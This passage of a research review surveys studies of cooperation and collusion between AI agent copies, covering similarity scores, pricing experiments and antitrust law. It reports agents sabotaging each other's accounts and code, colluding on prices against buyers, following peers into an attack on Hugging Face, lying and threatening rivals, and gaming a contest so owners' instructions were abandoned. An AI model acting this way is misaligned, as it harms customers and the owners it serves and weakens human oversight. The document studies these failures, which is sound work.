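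The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for five models, based on how often their answers to the same questions agreed. They also asked each model to read another model's answers and explanations and estimate how similar the two models were. These estimates were high throughout, even on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge on which the models often gave different answers.

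Almost all the models defected when the score measured their actual agreement on that exam. When the score came from their own estimates, based on answers and explanations, they achieved 62% of the possible gain over mutual defection. They cooperated more because they overestimated how similar they were. A defector could exploit this error by writing explanations that sound familiar.

The planning agents of Meulemans and colleagues, which settled on cooperation, inferred how similar they were from a record of past play rather than being given a score. They had played either with each other or separately against the same scripted opponents. Such a record also lets an agent predict how the other will respond in particular situations.

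### Similarity compared with contracts, mediation and repetition

Tewolde and colleagues tested four other ways to make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents:

- **Contracts** let players agree on payments that depend on their actions. Suppose a lone defector must pay the other player 2 points. It then keeps 1 point instead of 3, and cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other player does.
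- **Mediation** lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. For example, the mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate and defect if only one does.
- **Repetition** gave each match an 80% chance of continuing after every round. With these payoffs, 50% is enough for two grim triggers to be in equilibrium.
- **Reputation** changed the partner every round and showed each player its new partner's recent history. A second version also included the histories of that partner's earlier partners.

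The agents proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators themselves. Tewolde and colleagues prove that every mechanism can sustain cooperation in equilibrium, though the guarantee is weaker for the simpler version of reputation. The models' results varied much more across mechanisms. In the table below, 0% corresponds to everyone defecting and 100% to everyone cooperating. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which the more successful models spread.

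| Mechanism | Equal numbers of each model | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation with partners' histories | 23% | Not simulated |
| Reputation | 32% | Not simulated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |
| Similarity measured from answers | 2% to 73% | Not simulated |
| Similarity estimated by the models | 40% to 80% | Not simulated |

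The comparison favours similarity scores, which look competitive here. Their results come only from the prisoner's dilemma, the game in which the CoopEval models did best, while the other rows are averages over four games. The two studies also used different models.

The average also doesn't show whether some models exploit others. In this prisoner's dilemma, the percentage equals the share of decisions to cooperate. Five models would reach 80%, the best result for similarity, if four always cooperated and GPT 5.4 mini always defected. The similarity score would then lead the four to cooperate with a defector. If each model met every model once, including its own copy, GPT 5.4 mini would average 2.6 points and the others 1.6.

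Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that models do better with mechanisms that are easy to understand. A contract changes the payoffs directly, while a reputation system requires the agent to interpret other agents' histories. The models interpreted these histories poorly, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. Tewolde warns that the ranking of mechanisms applies to the particular versions tested.

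### When identical agents share resources and tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which agents could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same moment, which sharply reduced their rewards. An agent can gain by cooperating for a while and then defecting first, but only if the others don't have the same plan. Anthropic doesn't report the payoffs or the number of runs, so it is hard to know how common this outcome was.

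The same similarity also caused trouble outside these games. In one software project, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their working branch the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system with limited capacity, and each sent requests about 30 times per second to try to get its jobs through. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in actual use to vary more, because they will have different histories and run on different models.

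Anthropic also tested copies with incompatible tasks. In each episode, three instances of the same Claude model had to convert the same Python program, each into a different language. None of them knew about the others at first. They worked for up to four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic distinguishes three ways an episode could end: one agent locks the others out by force, all but one give up, or all three agree on a truce.

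Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. In a typical truce, the agents removed their hostile code, explained their conflicting instructions and asked a person to decide.

Anthropic gave every model the same conflict, so these differences are better evidence about the models than differences between studies with different prompts. The Mythos models often locked the others out first and only later reversed this and negotiated, so the differences do not simply reflect greater ability.

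A truce between copies is also weaker evidence of resistance to defectors. Every agent in an episode ran the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how Mythos 5 would fare against an agent that refused to negotiate. Some of its truces left owners without what they had asked for. In several episodes, the agents held a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest, and the losers abandoned their instructions. The agent using the language Rust had looked for a test that would seem neutral but it would probably win. Owners might be tempted to choose an agent that gives up less easily, and the same temptation undermines flexible learning rules.

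### What depends on the instructions

Some models behave differently when the prompt is reworded. Kundu and colleagues restated the similarity scores as differences, so that "80% similar" became "20% different". Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 mini behaved much as before. Gemma now cooperated only if the difference was exactly 0%. Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected, although it had cooperated at high rates from 60% similarity upwards when the prompt named a source for the score. Testing Claude Haiku 4.5 with a single prompt would therefore give a misleading picture of how it treats its copies.

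Even a model that behaves consistently in one experiment may do so because of its instructions. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated in Kundu and colleagues' main experiment, where its task was to maximise its own points. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked the same model for both cooperative strategies, using words such as "altruistic" and "prosocial", and selfish ones, using words such as "opportunistic" and "self-interested". Each model in their study described a strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into a program.

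In a public goods game with four players, Willis and colleagues ran every program against all possible sequences of opponents' moves. The programs cooperated at these average rates:

| Model | Cooperative instruction | Selfish instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% | 14% |

For Claude and GPT, changing the instruction made about twice as much difference as the largest gap between models given the same instruction. But when the programs played each other, groups using only Gemini's selfish programs still did well in this game, while groups made up mostly of GPT's selfish programs came close to the worst possible result. Groups using Claude's or GPT's programs did much worse once the share of cooperative programs fell to around 40%.

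Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and one of the two instructions. Users played in groups of 4 or 64 and tended to copy those who had earned more. Besides the public goods game, there was one in which half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, and one in which players harvested a resource that could run out. Each cell below gives the total payoff, from 0% for the worst possible result to 100% for the best, and then the share of users who ended up with the cooperative instruction:

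| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65%, 40% | 4%, 11% |
| Preventing a disaster | 57%, 18% | 23%, 9% |
| Shared resource | 91%, 56% | 15%, 19% |

In large groups, each player loses more by cooperating, and cooperation is harder to protect from defectors. The public goods game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. A player who contributes 1 point gets back 0.5 in a group of 4, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The programs also received only the number of players who had cooperated, not their identities, so they couldn't punish a particular defector. Small groups sometimes contained only cooperative programs by chance, and their high payoffs led others to copy them.

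This helps explain why successful models spread cooperation in CoopEval's repeated games but not in the study by Willis and colleagues. CoopEval's agents played in groups of two or three, so each agent's defection noticeably affected the others. Willis and colleagues also let users switch from cooperative to selfish instructions by copying others, while every agent in CoopEval was told to maximise its own points.

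The experiments with similarity scores mostly used smaller, cheaper models, and stronger ones may behave differently. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models tended to be more favourable to evidential decision theory. If this trend continues, stronger models may be more willing to cooperate with copies in a single round. Cuhel and colleagues found that models from different families can respond to the same instruction to be "rational" in opposite ways, so an instruction that works for one model may not work for another. However, the researchers could predict some of a model's behaviour from its choices in five to ten test scenarios. Their method explained about half the variation in held-out decisions, and up to 70% in the best case.

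## When cooperation between copies harms others

In the games so far, only the players' own payoffs counted. When the players are rival sellers, cooperating means keeping prices high, so their customers pay more. Mutual defection is ordinary price competition, which is better for customers. If several sellers deploy a learning rule that cooperates with its copies, prices can rise without any agreement between the sellers.

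### A prisoner's dilemma between sellers

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a market model that shows how much each side gains or loses. Two firms sell similar products that cost them 1 per unit. If they charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) / D units, where D = e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1.

The 1 in D represents customers who buy from neither firm. In a single round, the equilibrium is for both firms to charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. Suppose that these are the only two prices available. The buyers' gain is what the products are worth to them minus what they pay, which in this model is 25 × ln D:

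| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 | 72 | 116 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.47, firm 2 charges 1.92 | 37 | 12 | 59 | 108 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 34 | 34 | 33 | 101 |

The firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means charging the high price, 1.92. When both firms move from the low price to the high one, each earns about 12 more and the buyers lose about 39. If both firms play grim trigger, they can sustain the high price as long as each values the next round at least a fifth as much as the present one.

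Both requirements help keep prices high here. A rule that cooperates with its copy can charge 1.92, and a rule that resists defectors responds to a price cut by lowering its own price, which makes undercutting unprofitable.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

In a 2020 paper, Emilio Calvano and three co-authors had Q-learning algorithms set prices in this kind of market. Without being instructed to collude, the algorithms learned to charge more than the equilibrium price and to punish price cuts, with the punishment fading over several rounds. But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could easily exploit them.

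Language models can keep prices high without this training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, each instructed to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. The agents saw all recent prices but could not communicate, and nobody told them their rival was a program. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and both led to prices above the equilibrium. The first prompt stressed profit and produced nearly monopoly profits. The second mentioned the extra sales from undercutting, but the price still averaged 1.69. When the researchers repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the first prompt, the price averaged 1.79.

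The agents tended to answer a lower price with lower prices for several rounds, much as tit for tat does, and they wrote notes about avoiding price wars. To test whether an agent's notes affected its prices, the researchers reset the experiment to an earlier round and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more.

Prices also stayed high when the two firms used different prompts, but the agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting earned more than its rival. Owners therefore have some reason to deploy a less cooperative agent, as in other prisoner's dilemmas.

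Anthropic tested groups of three to eight agents with identical costs, each maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they used a public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum, because competing sellers with the same costs would also end up at the same price.

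Communication may explain why collusion survived in such large groups. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 that could not communicate with each other. Prices were 22% above the competitive level with two sellers and 36% with three, but only 11% with four and 3% with five.

Agents have also proposed collusion in a test that was not designed to study it. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a report by Andon Labs on Vending-Bench, its simulated vending-machine business. Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language models chose how much of several products to sell, and they divided the market among themselves.

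Whether copies keep prices high also depends on how their owners deploy them. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, mainly studied two sellers of an identical product, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Language-model agents that read the recent prices and set a new one every round kept prices high when playing against their copies. Agents that instead received a summary of past results and chose how likely they were to set each possible price over the next 25 rounds moved towards the competitive price when playing against their copies.

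Most older learning algorithms also ended up near the competitive price in this market. Copies of UCB, an algorithm that favours options it has not tried much, instead stayed near the highest price allowed. Bichler and colleagues conclude that regulators can't assess a pricing agent from its prompt and underlying model alone.

### Agreements, shared data and the law

US antitrust law forbids agreements to fix prices, but identical prices alone do not prove an agreement, because each seller may have chosen its price independently. Recent cases concern sellers that use the same pricing software. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), hotel guests sued several Atlantic City casino-hotels. They alleged that the hotels sent current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to the same program and followed its price recommendations 90% of the time. A lower court saw no agreement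 among the hotels themselves and dismissed the case, but the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit revived it on July 29, 2026.

Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), a law firm's analysis, contrasts this with a ruling less than a year earlier, when another appeals court upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels. According to another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), courts seem to be converging on allowing claims if rivals allegedly pooled confidential data through the software and rejecting them if the recommendations used no such data.

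Legislators have begun to regulate shared pricing algorithms. California's *Business and Professions Code section 16729* forbids using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt the prices it recommends. The law took effect in January 2026, and A&O Shearman's *California trains its sights on algorithmic collusion* notes that some see the conspiracy ban as mostly restating existing law. In New York, a federal court blocked part of a law on algorithmic rent-setting, as PYMNTS's *Court Ruling Adds Constitutional Wrinkle to Algorithmic Pricing Debate* (2026) reported in November.

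According to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a US Justice Department official similarly advised companies in September to know what data their pricing tools use and whether that data includes rivals' confidential information.

Antitrust law may not cover two copies that read only public prices and learn to punish price cuts. California's definition of a common pricing algorithm covers technology that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data, according to Lathrop GPM's *California Amends Cartwright Act to Prohibit Common Pricing Algorithms*. A language model that reads a rival's public prices might fit that definition, but the ban still requires a conspiracy or coercion.

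Rules that recognise copies by reading their code could be legally riskier for their owners. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's warning against adopting software on the understanding that rivals use it too and that it will help stabilise prices. The firm also advises against publishing details of a pricing algorithm, because regulators could treat this as communication with competitors. Agents that cooperate by reading each other's code depend on this kind of disclosure.

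### The same mistake at once

Copies can also do harm when none of them gains from it. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of making a certain mistake. If their errors are independent, one agent makes it on average, and the chance that all of them do is practically zero. If they are copies that always act alike, there is a 1% chance that all 100 make it. The average number of mistakes is the same, but when the copies err, people have no other agents to rely on.

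Anthropic's agents often acted alike even when they had many options. When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, more than half chose either a program that renders images by tracing light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar problems, although they could have warned each other.

In the overloaded job queue described earlier, sending requests more often helps an agent only if the others don't, and agents that reason alike all do it. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but agents could also use such a forum to fix prices.

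Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how well copies avoid making the same choice. They asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as to name a city. Some had to give the same answer as another participant and others a different one. The table shows how often two participants gave the same answer:

| Task | Two copies of a model | Two people |
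|---|---|---|
| Give the same answer | 72% | 31% |
| Give a different answer | 27% | 4% |

The models understood the second task and often reasoned that they should pick something obscure, but copies tended to pick the same obscure answer. Telling them they faced a copy had little effect. They did better when they first listed many answers and then chose one at random.

In an example about hiring, the same problem affects people who have no part in the game. Half of all applicants are highly productive, and two firms together have exactly enough jobs for them. Each firm's agent screens applicants by CV or by letter, which are equally informative. If the agents read the same document instead of different ones, the share of hires who are highly productive falls from 73% to 69%, so the share of highly productive applicants left without a job rises from 27% to 31%. When both agents read CVs,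 a highly productive applicant whose CV understates their productivity loses their chance at both firms.

Copies are also poor at checking each other. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) discusses the attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which some agents reasoned that they should continue because their peers were already doing it. Anderson argues that when one instance starts to misbehave in a particular situation, others are likely to follow. He recommends using models from a different family to monitor agents.

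### Protecting third parties

One remedy is to include outsiders in the welfare function that the copies maximise. In the pricing example, if the total payoff includes the buyers' gain, it is highest when both firms charge 1.47. A rule that always charges 1.47 is safe, because it guarantees a profit of 22. But two copies of this rule earn 22 each when they could earn 34, so their owners lose the whole benefit of cooperation.

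If the firms can charge any price, the remedy also stops being safe. The total is highest when both charge their cost of 1 and earn nothing, but an owner could earn nearly 7 by switching to an agent that charges 1.32. The other firm could not deter this by cutting its price, because in this model a firm that charges more than its cost always sells something and so makes a profit. Giving buyers less weight would leave the firms some profit, but the owners would have to agree on the weight. The agents would also need to know what buyers gain, and Fish and colleagues did not even tell their agents how demand depended on price.

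A narrower remedy is to cooperate only when outsiders don't lose. The copies would then compete on price but still cooperate in disputes that affect only their owners, so the rule could meet both demands in those disputes. But two games can have the same payoffs for the players and opposite effects on everyone else. An agent that observes only moves and payoffs cannot tell these games apart, and reading the other agent's code does not help. The agent needs information about outsiders, which its owner may have reason to withhold. It also needs a standard for what counts as a loss, because the condition, taken literally, would forbid selling a used car to one buyer if another wanted it too.

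A simple version of this remedy is to tell agents not to collude, and Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini agents responded to this instruction. Asking a model about its intentions is less useful. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no, although GPT-4 had kept prices high in their experiment.

Regulators could instead try to keep deployed models diverse. Keppo and colleagues tested how far different kinds of diversity lower prices in a market with two sellers:

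| The two sellers' agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two identical patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less market data | 7% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Larger and smaller language models | 21% |

Using models of different sizes did little to lower prices, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Other differences lowered prices much more. Keppo and colleagues also cite a study of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms raised margins only if all local competitors used them.

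Diversity also reduces correlated failure. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models gave the same answer less often than copies did, though still more often than people did. But diversity protects outsiders by making copies less likely to meet, so it also removes the harmless cooperation the rule was designed to achieve. Diversity depends on what all owners deploy, so a learning rule can't provide it. Sellers also have a reason to avoid it if they earn more when they all use similar agents.

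### Collusion in cooperative AI research

Researchers have recognised this problem from the start. In 2020, Dafoe and his co-authors warned that better cooperation could harm those left out of it and weaken competition that benefits society. Hammond and colleagues classed collusion as a failure in 2025. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) then looked for measures against human collusion that would also work on AI agents.

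The US Justice Department offers leniency to companies that confess to collusion. This works partly because each conspirator fears that another will confess first. If agents themselves could report collusion, a rule that never betrays its copies would weaken this measure.

Anderson describes a conflict between training agents to cooperate and training them to resist exploitation. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under the direction of others contributed to the Hugging Face attack, because it made them more willing to defer to other agents. After Anthropic trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals and form illegal cartels in a competitive version of Vending-Bench. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to the combination of this training and training on business tasks, and it disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.
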